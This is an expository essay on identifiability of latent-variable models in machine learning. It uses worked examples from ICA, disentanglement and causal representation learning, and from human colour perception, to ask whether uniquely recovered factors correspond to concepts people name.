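# Identifiable latent factors and human-meaningful concepts

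## Latent factors, identifiability and the step to human concepts

A latent factor is an unobserved variable that a modeller assumes helps produce the data. For example, a geneticist may explain the activity of thousands of genes by a few biological processes in each cell, and a vision researcher may explain the pixels of a photograph by the objects and lighting in the scene. Identifiability theory, a branch of statistics, studies when data and stated assumptions determine such factors uniquely, apart from harmless differences such as order and units. Machine-learning researchers have taken up the theory partly because they hope the recovered factors will be human concepts, meaning distinctions that a person or community draws among observations and can name or use.

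In a simple example, each picture shows one coloured disc on a white background, and the pictures differ only in the disc's horizontal position, size and colour, which ranges from red to blue. These three values are the latent factors, written z = (z₁, z₂, z₃). A drawing program turns them into an image x, which at 64 by 64 pixels and three colour channels is a list of 12,288 numbers. This program is the mixing function f in x = f(z). A generative model consists of a mixing function and a distribution over the latent factors, which describes how often large discs or red ones occur, for example. If the pictures came from this program, then position, size and colour are also the generating factors, meaning the latent factors of the process that produced the data. A learner sees only the pictures and has to infer f and z from them.

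### What identifiability means

In the strict sense, a model is identifiable when no two settings of its parameters give the same distribution of observations. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses will determine it. A computer could instead simulate the coin by drawing a hidden number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reporting heads when the number is positive. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same chance of heads as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, so no number of tosses can distinguish them.

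Models with latent factors have this problem on a larger scale, because we can re-describe the factors and adjust the mixing function to compensate. For any invertible map m on the factors, x = f(z) = f(m⁻¹(m(z))), so the new factors m(z), with a mixing function that first undoes m and then applies f, produce exactly the same pictures. In the disc example, if z₁ is the position of the centre and z₂ is the radius, then z₁ − z₂ is the left edge and z₁ + z₂ is the right edge. A drawing program that takes the left edge, right edge and colour can draw every picture the original draws, with the same frequency.

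Which re-descriptions count depends on the assumptions. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, made this exact. The modeller states a set of allowed mixing functions and a set of allowed distributions for the factors. An indeterminacy is then a map m that leads from one allowed model to another with the same distribution of data. Xi and Bloem-Reddy proved that the indeterminacies are precisely the maps that pass two tests:

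- the adjusted mixing function f∘m⁻¹ is still an allowed function;
- the distribution of m(z) is still an allowed distribution.

Tightening either set of assumptions can therefore remove indeterminacies but never add them. If the only remaining map is the identity, which leaves every factor unchanged, the model is strongly identifiable. Otherwise it is identifiable "up to" the remaining maps. The models that these maps connect form an equivalence class, meaning that neither the data nor the assumptions can distinguish between them.

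Suppose the modeller of the discs assumes that the factors are statistically independent. If centre and radius are independent and neither is Gaussian, the two edges depend on each other, so the edge description fails the test on distributions. If centre and radius are both Gaussian with equal spread, the edges come out independent and Gaussian too, and the edge description survives. (Independence does not dispose of every rival, since many nonlinear re-descriptions preserve it.)

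Two classical linear methods differ in how fully the data determine the factors. Factor analysis assumes that the factors are standard Gaussians, so any rotation of them fits the data equally well. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the factors are independent and not Gaussian, which determines them except for their order and scale.

### Recovery up to order and scale

Theorems for nonlinear mixing functions usually aim at something close to the ICA result. If ẑ stands for the learned factors, the goal is a permutation π and invertible functions h₁, …, hₙ of one variable each, such that

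ẑᵢ = hᵢ(z_π(i)) for every i.

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, call this component-wise identifiability. A learner of the disc pictures achieves it if its three outputs are, for example, colour on a scale from blue to red, the disc's area, and the distance from the disc's centre to the right-hand margin. A learner that outputs the positions of the disc's two edges does not achieve it, because each position depends on both the centre and the radius.

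*Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter target, recovery up to permutation alone, as the gold standard, because the order of the factors seldom matters for later use. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes a looser target, recovery by blocks, in which a group of learned coordinates matches a group of true ones, but the individual coordinates within the groups need not match. For example, centre and radius might be recovered as an inseparable pair, and colour on its own.

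Machine-learning researchers often call the same goal disentanglement. *Representation Learning* (2012), an influential review, starts from the observation that the factors explaining a dataset tend to change independently of each other, and that only a few change from one moment to the next. It raises the question of how a learner might separate, for instance, objects from their shadows. Early work took disentanglement to mean finding statistically independent coordinates. Independence turned out to be too weak to determine the factors, and Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, report that researchers then moved to definitions based on identification. Moran and Aragam define disentanglement by the formula above.

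*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives a slightly weaker definition that is more useful for distinguishing the ideas. In a disentangled representation, each coordinate carries information about at most one generating factor. The paper makes this precise with interventions, which set a variable to a value from outside, regardless of what normally determines it. If one factor is held fixed while all the others are set to any values, the coordinate for that factor should not change. Component-wise recovery implies disentanglement in this sense, but the converse is false. For example, a representation with two coordinates for size and none for colour is disentangled but has lost the colour factor.

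### Who wants such guarantees

ICA was developed to unmix signals. Given four recordings that each blend the same four sources, linear ICA can recover the sources, and neuroscientists use it to locate sources of activity in the brain. Nonlinear ICA aims to do the same when the mixing function can take almost any form. Hyvärinen and colleagues consider it futile to interpret the quantities in a model that is not identifiable. In such a model, a different set of quantities would have fitted the data just as well. The researchers also name uses that require no interpretation. A single recovered component might serve as a biomarker for a disease or as a feature that carries over to new patients.

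Causal representation learning has the larger aim of finding both the latent factors and the cause-and-effect relations among them. Moran and Aragam motivate it by separating generation from understanding. A model can produce realistic images while its internal variables remain arbitrary, because many different sets of variables yield the same images. Arbitrary variables are not good enough for a biologist who treats cells with a drug and photographs them. The drug acts on features that show up across many pixels, while changing a single pixel corresponds to nothing one could do to a cell. Similarly, genes that act together may be better treated as one variable, a gene program, than as hundreds. Researchers in this field hope models built on such variables will be easier to interpret and transfer better to new conditions.

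Identifiability also matters to people who study the insides of trained neural networks. They often use sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few active features from a large set. Analysts then inspect and label the features. Kong and colleagues worry that, without theory, such labelling may reflect the analyst's biases. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) urges interpretability researchers to state their claims in causal terms. It points out that anyone who takes the features to be *the* concepts in a network is making an identifiability claim. Training alone produces only a sparse set of features that reconstructs the activity well.

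In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study when networks learn interpretable representations by asking when supervised learning recovers the true latent variables behind the data. They prove that if a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are latent variables, the best encoders are linear in those variables. In one of their two settings, adding non-negative activity and a preference for low energy use then forces each neuron to encode exactly one latent variable.

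### The argument in three premises

Zhou and Klindt start with interpretable representations and study the recovery of true latent variables. The step connecting the two can be written as an argument with three premises.

1. The assumptions single out one set of factors: every allowed model that fits the data has the same latent factors, up to permutation and element-wise transformation.
2. The data have a true set of factors, and this is it.
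3. Those factors are the ones people name.

So the recovered factors are human concepts.

For the disc pictures, premise 1 is that every model meeting the assumptions returns centre, radius and colour, and that none returns the two edges. Premise 2 is that the program that drew the pictures took centre, radius and colour as its inputs. Premise 3 is that people sort and describe the pictures by the disc's position, size and colour. A mathematical proof can establish premise 1 for a given class of models, but premise 2 depends on where the data came from, and premise 3 depends on the people who look at the pictures.

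Authors seldom state the full argument, but its conclusion is common. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) come close to stating all of it in *Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models*. They write that disentanglement methods capture the process that generated the data, and so the factors are "aligned well with human understanding and hence, are highly interpretable". A few paragraphs later they are more cautious, calling it "tempting" to treat generating factors as concepts and objecting that the concepts people need vary with the task. Their example uses dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes that vary in shape, size, rotation and position. The generating factors are the same for every task, but checking for a heart in the left half of the image requires a concept that combines shape with horizontal position, while checking for one in the top half requires a concept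 that combines shape with vertical position.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) link latent factors to human concepts with less hesitation in their survey *Disentangled Representation Learning*. They write that separating the factors of variation gives variables "with semantic meaning" and imitates how humans understand an object. They illustrate this with Shapes3D, another synthetic dataset, whose six factors are the size, shape and colour of an object, the colours of the wall and the floor, and the viewing angle. *Where and What?* (2021) presents it as an ideal that disentangled factors should coincide with the "natural concepts summarized by humans". Moran and Aragam do not take the step from latent factors to human concepts, and treat identifiability as necessary but not sufficient for interpretability.

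Other work treats premise 3 as a background assumption about the generating factors. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) introduces z as the "semantically meaningful" factors behind an observation, such as the content of an image and the positions of the objects in it. Joshi and colleagues describe causal representation learning in general as assuming that "ground-truth human-interpretable latent variables" produce the data. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) note that the usual scores for models measure how well learned coordinates match the generating factors, which researchers presume to be interpretable. Ross and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had compared those scores with what people understand.

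Some recent theorems build the match between latent factors and human concepts into their terminology. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) start from the familiar equation x = f(z) and call the entries of z concepts. They cite psychological research on how children learn by comparing examples. A child can tell sharks from turtles, which both live in the ocean, because sharks have sleek bodies and turtles have shells. Their main theorem concerns data sorted into classes, such as sharks and turtles. If the classes differ in enough ways, a learner can recover all the latent variables that depend on class, up to permutation and element-wise transformation. The paper presents this result as a guarantee of correctness for concept learning.

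Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask in their subtitle whether predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) is enough to learn "human-interpretable concepts" from data. In their model, a set c of discrete latent variables generates the text. Under conditions on how varied the tokens are and how nearly the text determines c, they show that a language model's internal representation of a passage x is approximately

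A·[log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b,

a linear function of the log-probabilities of each possible setting of the latent variables, given the passage. The theorem would hold for any discrete variables that met the conditions. Liu and colleagues call them human-interpretable when they define c, before the proof begins, and none of the conditions mentions people.

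## Identifiable means unique under stated assumptions

Premise 1 is that only one set of factors, up to order and element-wise transformation, is consistent with the data and the modeller's assumptions. This is false for many popular models, and the simplest counterexample involves Gaussian factors.

### Rotating Gaussian factors

Two independent standard Gaussian factors have the joint density

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

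This depends on the factors only through z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin, so a scatter plot of them is round and has no preferred axes. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the new factors (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are again independent standard Gaussians. Now suppose that a matrix B mixes the original factors into the data. For any rotation P,

x = Bz = (BPᵀ)(Pz).

This is the re-description x = f(m⁻¹(m(z))), where m is a rotation. The factors Pz and the matrix BPᵀ give the same distribution of data as z and B, so more data does not help. Hyvärinen and colleagues also explain the failure by counting. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution completely, and n observed variables have only about n²/2 distinct covariances, too few to fix the n² entries of a square mixing matrix.

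Other distributions have no such symmetry. If each factor is spread evenly over an interval, the scatter plot is a square, and turning it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. In a diamond the range of one coordinate depends on the value of the other, so the rotated factors are no longer independent. More generally, Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if the mixing is linear and invertible, the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, then the data determine the factors up to order and scale. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) restate this result in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) traces the limit on Gaussian factors to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. By that theorem, two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent of each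 other only if every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian.

### Two unique answers from the same data

Uniqueness in this sense is relative to a criterion. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent, non-Gaussian sources with mean zero and unit variance, and suppose an analyst observes

x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ + 2s₂.

Each observed variable has variance 2² + 1² = 5, and their covariance is 2·1 + 1·2 = 4, so the covariance matrix is [[5, 4], [4, 5]]. Principal component analysis (PCA) is used to find perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, while ICA is used to find statistically independent combinations of the variables.

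| | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|
| Components, from the data | (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 | (2x₁ − x₂)/3 and (2x₂ − x₁)/3 |
| The same, in terms of the sources | 3(s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 | s₁ and s₂ |
| Variances | 9 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Left undetermined | sign and order | sign and order |

Both answers are unique, but they differ. The principal components are uncorrelated but not independent. If the sources are uniformly distributed from −√3 to √3, for example, the sum can reach its maximum only when both sources do, and then the difference must be zero. PCA also depends on the units. If the analyst doubles the scale of x₁, the first principal component weights the original x₁ about 4.6 times as heavily as x₂, while ICA still returns s₁ and s₂.

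Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are pupils' marks in algebra and geometry, measured from the class average. A teacher would probably recognise the sum as being good at mathematics and the difference as being better at algebra than at geometry. ICA would return two independent influences on the marks, which the teacher may or may not be able to name. Neither calculation supplies names, and in this case ICA's output may well be harder to name even though it recovers the true sources. Moran and Aragam note that principal components in general are well defined but often lack a clear interpretation.

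### Why independence fails for nonlinear mixing

Comon's theorem assumes linear mixing. Without that assumption, independence hardly constrains the factors, as Georges Darmois's 1952 construction shows.

A child's age and height are strongly dependent. A doctor's growth chart converts the height into a percentile among children of the same age. At every age these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the percentile is independent of age. Age and height-for-age are therefore two independent factors from which we can compute age and height exactly. For any two continuous variables, the construction is

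y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

y₁ and y₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With more variables, each one becomes its percentile among cases with the same values for all the earlier variables. The inverse of this calculation serves as the mixing function.

But we could equally have started with height, and the factors would then be height and a child's age percentile among children that tall. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) makes the general point that the order of the observed variables is arbitrary and a different order gives a different solution. Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that one can even start from an arbitrary function of age and height, then reshape the resulting factors so that each has exactly the distribution of a true one. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the outcome absurd, since independence alone would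 let any observed variable count as an independent component.

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen turned this into a general result on nonlinear ICA in 1999. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) restates their proof, which constructs independent factors one at a time for any number of variables and shows that the result is far from unique. According to Buchholz and colleagues, the 1999 paper also contains a different family of alternative solutions, based on maps that move individual points but leave the overall distribution unchanged. For example, with two standard Gaussian factors, you can rotate every circle around the origin by an angle that depends on its radius. The scatter plot looks the same, but each new factor is a nonlinear mix of the old ones.

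So for the pictures of coloured discs, even a learner given the distributions of position, size and colour, and the fact that they are independent, could not distinguish these factors from blends of them.

### The 2019 impossibility theorem and its experiments

Many machine-learning researchers were nevertheless trying to disentangle images by encouraging independence. They mostly used variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them, with a penalty that pushes the numbers towards a simple distribution. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, presented in 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that no such method can work for arbitrary generative models. For any two or more independent factors with a density, they constructed infinitely many rivals in four steps:

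1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform.
2. Convert each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the result with a matrix that has no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, one coordinate at a time.

The new factors have the same joint distribution as the old ones, yet almost everywhere a change in any old factor changes all the new ones. Both sets generate the same images. If a learner that sees only images is disentangled with respect to one set, it is entangled with respect to the other. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged that similar results were already known in ICA and causality. They added an explicit construction of two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other.

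They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six strengths of the penalty, seven datasets and 50 random seeds (a seed fixes a network's random starting point). They scored the models on six measures of disentanglement. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed.

This matters because one cannot pick out the good runs without knowing the true factors, which all six measures require. Locatello and colleagues tried choosing settings on one dataset and using them elsewhere. Settings that scored best in one run matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and measure with a new seed. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the measure also changed. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the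 Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures do not always agree on which models are disentangled.

The theorem covers arbitrary generative models and would hold even if every network in the experiment had succeeded. The experiment tested methods from 2017 and 2018 on small, mostly artificial images. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged that real data might have structure that suitable inductive biases (built-in preferences among solutions that fit equally well) could exploit. They asked researchers to state these biases openly and suggested using time, grouped examples or interaction with the world, as much of the later theory has done.

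### What restores uniqueness

*A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) divides the usual ways to make nonlinear ICA identifiable into two kinds: variation in the distribution of the factors, and limits on the mixing function. Causal representation learning also uses interventions.

**Time and auxiliary variables.** Suppose that a recording falls into known segments, and that the factors are independent within each segment but their distributions change from one to the next. Each segment is then an environment, a dataset that shares the mixing function with the others but differs in the distribution of latent factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch why this helps. In segment τ, the log-density of an observation is

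log p_τ(x) = Σᵢ [bᵢ(sᵢ) + λ_τ,ᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ)] + log |det J(x)|.

Here bᵢ and qᵢ are fixed functions of factor i, λ_τ,ᵢ is a number that varies between segments, and the last term accounts for how the unmixing function stretches space. Subtracting the same expression for segment 0 removes everything that does not change:

Σᵢ (λ_τ,ᵢ − λ₀,ᵢ) qᵢ(sᵢ).

Any alternative model must give the same total in every segment. If there are more segments than factors, and the segments vary enough, these equations imply that the alternative model's functions q̃ᵢ(s̃ᵢ) are linear mixtures of the true qᵢ(sᵢ). Linear ICA can then separate these mixtures.

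This recovers qᵢ(sᵢ), which may carry less information than sᵢ. If only the variance of a factor changes between segments, qᵢ is the square of the factor, so the sign is lost. A disc ten pixels left of the middle would get the same value as one ten pixels to the right. Methods that rely on each factor's dependence on its own past do better, recovering each factor up to a monotonic rescaling. Any observed variable that changes the distributions suitably can also replace the segment number, such as a patient's identity or the country where a survey took place.

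**Limits on the mixing function.** Buchholz and colleagues studied which classes of nonlinear mixing function are narrow enough to make the factors identifiable. If the function is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles locally, independent factors are determined up to order, sign, a shift and a common scale, provided that at most one is Gaussian and their densities meet mild conditions. Requiring the function to preserve volume is not enough. For orthogonal maps, where small changes in different factors push the observation in perpendicular directions, they could rule out only alternative solutions close to the true one. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) presents a full identifiability result for orthogonal mixing of independent factors, again with at most one Gaussian.

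We can use orthogonality to choose between descriptions of the discs. Moving the centre to the right uncovers pixels on the left rim and covers pixels on the right, while increasing the radius covers pixels on both sides. If we multiply these two effects pixel by pixel and add up the products, the sum is zero, so the effects are orthogonal and the description by centre and radius meets this condition. The description by left and right edge fails, because moving either edge alone also changes the disc's top and bottom, where the two effects overlap. If the pictures showed horizontal bars of fixed height, however, both descriptions would meet the condition, and the choice would depend on how the factors are distributed.

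**Sparse mixing.** Each factor may affect only some of the observed variables. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that, if the pattern of this sparsity is suitable, independent factors can be identified up to permutation and component-wise transformation, without auxiliary variables. Under further conditions the transformation is linear. Moran and Aragam describe an equivalent requirement, called the subset condition. For any two factors, each must affect an observed variable that the other does not. This is plausible for genes, since some respond to one biological process and not to others. It fails for the discs, because every pixel that a disc can reach depends on the disc's position, size and colour.

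Most results that use environments require the learner to know which environment each observation came from. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) removes this requirement when the factors form a mixture of Gaussian clusters and the mixing function is piecewise linear. Two clusters are typically enough, whereas earlier methods needed more than 2d labelled environments for d Gaussian factors. The factors are determined only up to a linear map and a shift, and the map may blend all of them. To determine them up to order, scale and shift, Wu has to assume that they are independent within each cluster. Wu says the method "trades one assumption profile for another".

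**Interventions.** Latent factors that cause one another are not independent, so the conditions above often fail for them. Experiments can help when the factors follow a linear causal model with Gaussian noise and are mixed nonlinearly. Moran and Aragam report that a learner can then recover every factor element-wise, along with the causal graph, if it has data from a perfect intervention on each factor in turn. A perfect intervention cuts a factor off from its causes.

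Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, object that this is seldom realistic. An experimenter who does not yet know the latent variables can hardly change exactly one of them, and may be unable to cut that variable off from its causes. They study weaker, "soft" interventions, which alter how a variable depends on its causes without removing the dependence. A learner can still recover the graph, but not all of the variables. Suppose altitude affects temperature and snowfall, and temperature also affects snowfall. Because altitude affects everything that temperature affects, a learner can recover temperature only as some blend of the two. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that no method can remove this ambiguity in their setting.

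Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, found a common pattern behind about 30 identifiability theorems. In each, certain datasets or views are known to share a property, such as the values of some factors or their distribution, and the method looks for the part of the representation that preserves this property. The property, which need not be causal, separates the factors that have it from those that do not. Factors that always share it together are recovered only as a group, still mixed with one another.

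### What the assumptions are about

The conditions in these theorems concern the shapes of distributions, the number of environments, the derivatives of the mixing function, and which factors affect which measurements. Whether they hold doesn't depend on anyone looking at the data. If the factors meet these conditions, no rival that also meets them fits the data, but a rival that meets other conditions may fit just as well, as the principal components did with the pupils' marks.

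The exception is when people's own labels serve as the auxiliary variable, as concept labels do in some theorems. Other theorems tend to bring in human concepts only through their wording. The main proposition of *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* assumes, among other things, that each latent coordinate "corresponds to a distinct underlying concept". Identifiability follows from orthogonality and the distribution of the factors, so the mathematical result would be the same without the remark about concepts.

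### Can the assumptions be tested?

A defender of premise 1 can reply that some of these assumptions have good independent support. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that variances that change over time seem to be prominent in brain recordings and natural video, so a method that relies on them uses a real feature of the data. In a laboratory, the experimenter often knows that an intervention took place, even if its exact target is uncertain.

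Data can also show that some assumptions are false. With the pupils' marks, an analyst can check whether the components that ICA returns are independent. If the mixing were strongly nonlinear, usually no two weighted sums of the marks would be independent. But this check is less informative when the model is more flexible. If the model allows any smooth mixing function, Darmois's construction always produces independent factors, so finding independent factors is no evidence that they are the right ones.

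Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested several methods on a physical apparatus, a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. Its five inputs are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The images contain enough information to recover all five, since a simple network trained with the correct answers did so reliably.

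The methods that had to find the inputs without those answers did not recover them consistently. One of them uses data from interventions. The researchers gave it 60,000 images, with inputs drawn to match its causal assumptions, and its recovered factors had a mean correlation of 0.285 with the true ones, where 1 would be perfect. On images from a noise-free simulation of the same tunnel, the mean correlation was 0.891. Gamella and colleagues concluded that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing process, which its implementation assumes is absent. Another method, which compares different views of the same scene, failed to separate the two filter angles, even when one view included a sensor that measured one of the angles almost perfectly.

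This is good evidence that assumptions about mixing are testable, and that harmless-looking ones can be false in a very simple system. Gamella and colleagues could grade the methods because they had set the inputs themselves and so knew the true factors. But they had also chosen how the inputs were related, so they could not test assumptions about how causes are related in nature. They add that only failure is really informative, because a method that works in the tunnel may not work elsewhere. Researchers can still notice a mismatch between assumptions and data when nobody knows the true factors. Yao and colleagues cite a dataset from ecology experiments that has both multiple views and interventions. Existing methods for either kind of data did not directly apply to it because their assumptions did not match.

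The reply therefore supports premise 1 in favourable cases, mainly where the mixing is simple or the experimenter controls the factors, but it does not support premise 3. Suppose a method recovered all five inputs of the light tunnel. The filters dim the light by an amount that depends on the difference between their angles, and each angle on its own appears only as a faint halo at the edge of the picture. Someone sorting the photographs would probably describe them as bright or dim, and brightness depends on all five inputs together. That person might have no concept for the angle of the first filter, even if every assumption about the mixing function passed its test.

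## What makes a concept human-meaningful

Premise 3 is that the recovered factors are the distinctions people name. To test it, we need a description of people's concepts that does not assume those concepts are the generating factors.

### Generating factors and a person's vocabulary

Marconato and colleagues distinguish the factors that generate an observation from the concepts a person uses to describe it. Generating factors G produce an observation X, such as a picture. A machine encodes X into an internal representation M, while a person encodes it into a vocabulary H of properties that the person has names for. G contains everything needed to determine the picture, while H contains only what matters to the observer, so the two may be "arbitrarily different". What belongs in H depends on the person's background and expertise, and perhaps on the task.

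If people read their concepts off the picture, then H = h(X) for some function h. Since X = f(G), H = h(f(G)), so every concept is some function of the generating factors. Premise 3 requires each concept to depend on a single factor and each factor to have a concept. No general fact about f or h guarantees this.

Marconato and colleagues give two examples of a gap between G and H. A colour-blind observer may not be able to distinguish certain wavelengths of light, even though those wavelengths help cause the image. And an apple looks ripe because of biological processes that most people know nothing about. People instead use redness, which Marconato and colleagues describe as not causally related to the apple's appearance. Redness is easy for people to understand because it has been useful to them, both in evolution and in culture.

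Redness is not a cause of the photograph only if "redness" means the observer's classification of the apple as red, which comes after the photograph. No concept in H causes the photograph in that sense, because the model places H downstream of X. In another sense, the apple's colour does help cause the photograph, since pigments in the skin affect the light that reaches the camera.

Marconato and colleagues conclude that the concepts in H are understandable by definition. A machine's representation therefore has to match H, but we still have to find out what a particular person's H contains.

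### Two questions about a recovered factor

Moran and Aragam separate two questions: whether anyone can interpret a factor, and whether an interpretable factor corresponds to a meaningful concept. Identifiability helps answer the first, and the mixing function can help further. In a linear model, each factor has loadings, numbers that show how strongly it affects each measurement. If the genes with large loadings on one factor are all known to help cells divide, a biologist can interpret the factor as cell division. As a working definition, factor analysts have called a group of measurements "scientifically meaningful" if they vary together. A computer can check whether they do, but measurements can also vary together for reasons of no scientific interest.

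According to Moran and Aragam, there is no formal way to decide whether a factor corresponds to a meaningful concept, because "meaningful" has no formal definition, depends on context and is subjective. Their example is size, a nearly universal concept that can refer to physical size, file size or population size. All three measure largeness, but in units that cannot be compared. A four-megabyte photograph of a city might show the homes of three million people, and a factor labelled "size" could track either number. Even for the coloured discs, size could mean the radius or the area. These count as the same factor under recovery up to element-wise transformation, but someone who asks for a disc "twice as big" has to choose between them.

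Concepts also vary from person to person. Marconato and colleagues point out that a doctor may need the term "intraepithelial" (within the layer of cells that covers a surface of the body) to understand a diagnosis, while a patient may not understand the term at all. Labels from an existing dataset may not solve this problem, because a given expert may not understand them or may define the same terms differently.

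### Where factors and concepts come apart

A factor may be real but have no name. For example, a method might find a factor that raises the activity of forty genes that no biologist has ever grouped together. People can come to name such a factor later, just as they ate ripe apples long before chemists identified ethylene, the gas that triggers ripening. People can also learn new concepts from machines.

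A concept may combine several factors. For example, whether a disc touches the right-hand edge of a picture depends on both its centre and its radius. A learner that recovered both factors would have enough information to determine whether the disc touches the edge, but neither factor alone would be the concept. Sinha and colleagues use the example of a heart in the left half of an image. They suggest that in more complex datasets, single factors may not correspond to helpful cues, while combinations of them are easy to understand.

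A human-meaningful concept also need not be a cause of the data. If a program draws a large red disc in the middle of a white background, viewers who know the flag of Japan will notice the resemblance at once and may remember the picture by it. But the program has no input for resembling a flag, and the resemblance depends on the viewer's knowledge as well as on the picture.

Finally, a factor may be a nuisance. In biology, for example, measurements can differ because samples were processed on different days or machines, which is called a batch effect. Such a factor is a true cause of the data and is easy to name, so a method that recovers every factor will recover it too, even though biologists want to remove it. Moran and Aragam expect real data to contain both meaningful and spurious factors, and say that how to handle them is an open question. One direction they mention is to let some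 factors affect most of the measurements and others only a few. That would help if nuisances always affected most measurements, but some may affect only a few, such as a faulty probe that distorts the readings of just three genes.

### Colour

In the disc pictures, colour is a single input to a program, and everybody has names for it. Outside a drawing program, the light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on two things. One is the spectrum of the light source, E(λ), which gives its power at each wavelength λ. The other is the surface's reflectance, R(λ), the fraction of light at that wavelength that the surface sends back. The eye receives the product E(λ)R(λ). Three types of cone cell then add up this light across wavelengths, each with its own sensitivity Sₖ(λ):

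cₖ = ∫ E(λ) R(λ) Sₖ(λ) dλ, for k = short, middle, long.

Measuring light at 31 wavelengths, from 400 to 700 nanometres in steps of 10, gives 31 numbers, which the cones reduce to three. Many different spectra must therefore produce the same responses. Two lights are metamers if they differ physically but look the same.

The following sensitivities are rounded for illustration. The short-wavelength cones hardly respond to any of these lights.

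| Response to one unit of light | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-wavelength cones | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Long-wavelength cones | 8 | 9 | 3 |

Five units of yellow light give responses of 30 and 45. Three units of green mixed with seven units of red also give 30 and 45, so a viewer sees the same yellow. Most screens make yellow this way. People with one form of colour blindness have no long-wavelength cones, so they have only the response of 30 and cannot distinguish the five units of yellow from three units of green alone. So H makes fewer distinctions than G, and which ones it lacks depends on the person's eyes.

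Colour words follow the reflectance of a surface more closely than the light that enters the eye, so they do not simply follow the cone responses either. Doubling the illumination E and halving the reflectance R leaves their product unchanged, so grey paper in bright light can send the eye exactly the same light as white paper in dim light. People who can see the surroundings will usually still call one sheet grey and the other white. This gives premise 3 some support, because reflectance is a generating factor. But colour words correspond only loosely to reflectance, since a jacket and trousers with different reflectance curves may match under the lamps in a shop and clash in daylight.

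A method that recovered E and R exactly would therefore return two whole curves. We could use them to work out which surfaces would look alike to a person with given cones under a given lamp, but we would have to supply the facts about the person ourselves.

### Attending to one dimension at a time

Psychologists can directly study the dimensions people perceive. In the 1970s Wendell Garner popularised a set of tasks that test whether people can attend to one dimension while ignoring another. Participants sort stimuli into two categories as fast as possible, such as sorting colour chips into light and dark. The experimenter holds a second dimension (such as vividness) fixed, varies it in step with the first, or varies it independently.

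If people respond faster when the two dimensions vary together and slower when the second varies independently, the dimensions are integral. If neither change affects their speed, the dimensions are separable. Algom and Fitousi, in *Half a century of research on garner interference and the separability-integrality distinction*, credit Garner with the accepted definition of the distinction, which requires several such tests to support the same conclusion. Fitousi (2023), in *Dimensional Interaction is Driven by Feature Integration*, says people process integral dimensions as a single whole.

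People can thus have a word for a dimension without being able to attend to it alone. *What Causes Garner Interference?* tested the lightness and vividness of colours, and the width and height of rectangles. A drawing program could take width and height as independent inputs, and a learner might recover both. People have names for both too, yet variation in one interferes with sorting rectangles by the other.

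Integral dimensions also raise the problem of rotation again. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge the overall difference between integral stimuli by something like straight-line distance, √(d₁² + d₂²), and between separable stimuli by something like the sum d₁ + d₂. Rotating the axes changes the sum but not the straight-line distance, just as it doesn't change the round scatter plot of two Gaussian factors. People's similarity judgements for integral dimensions may therefore not distinguish one choice of axes from another.

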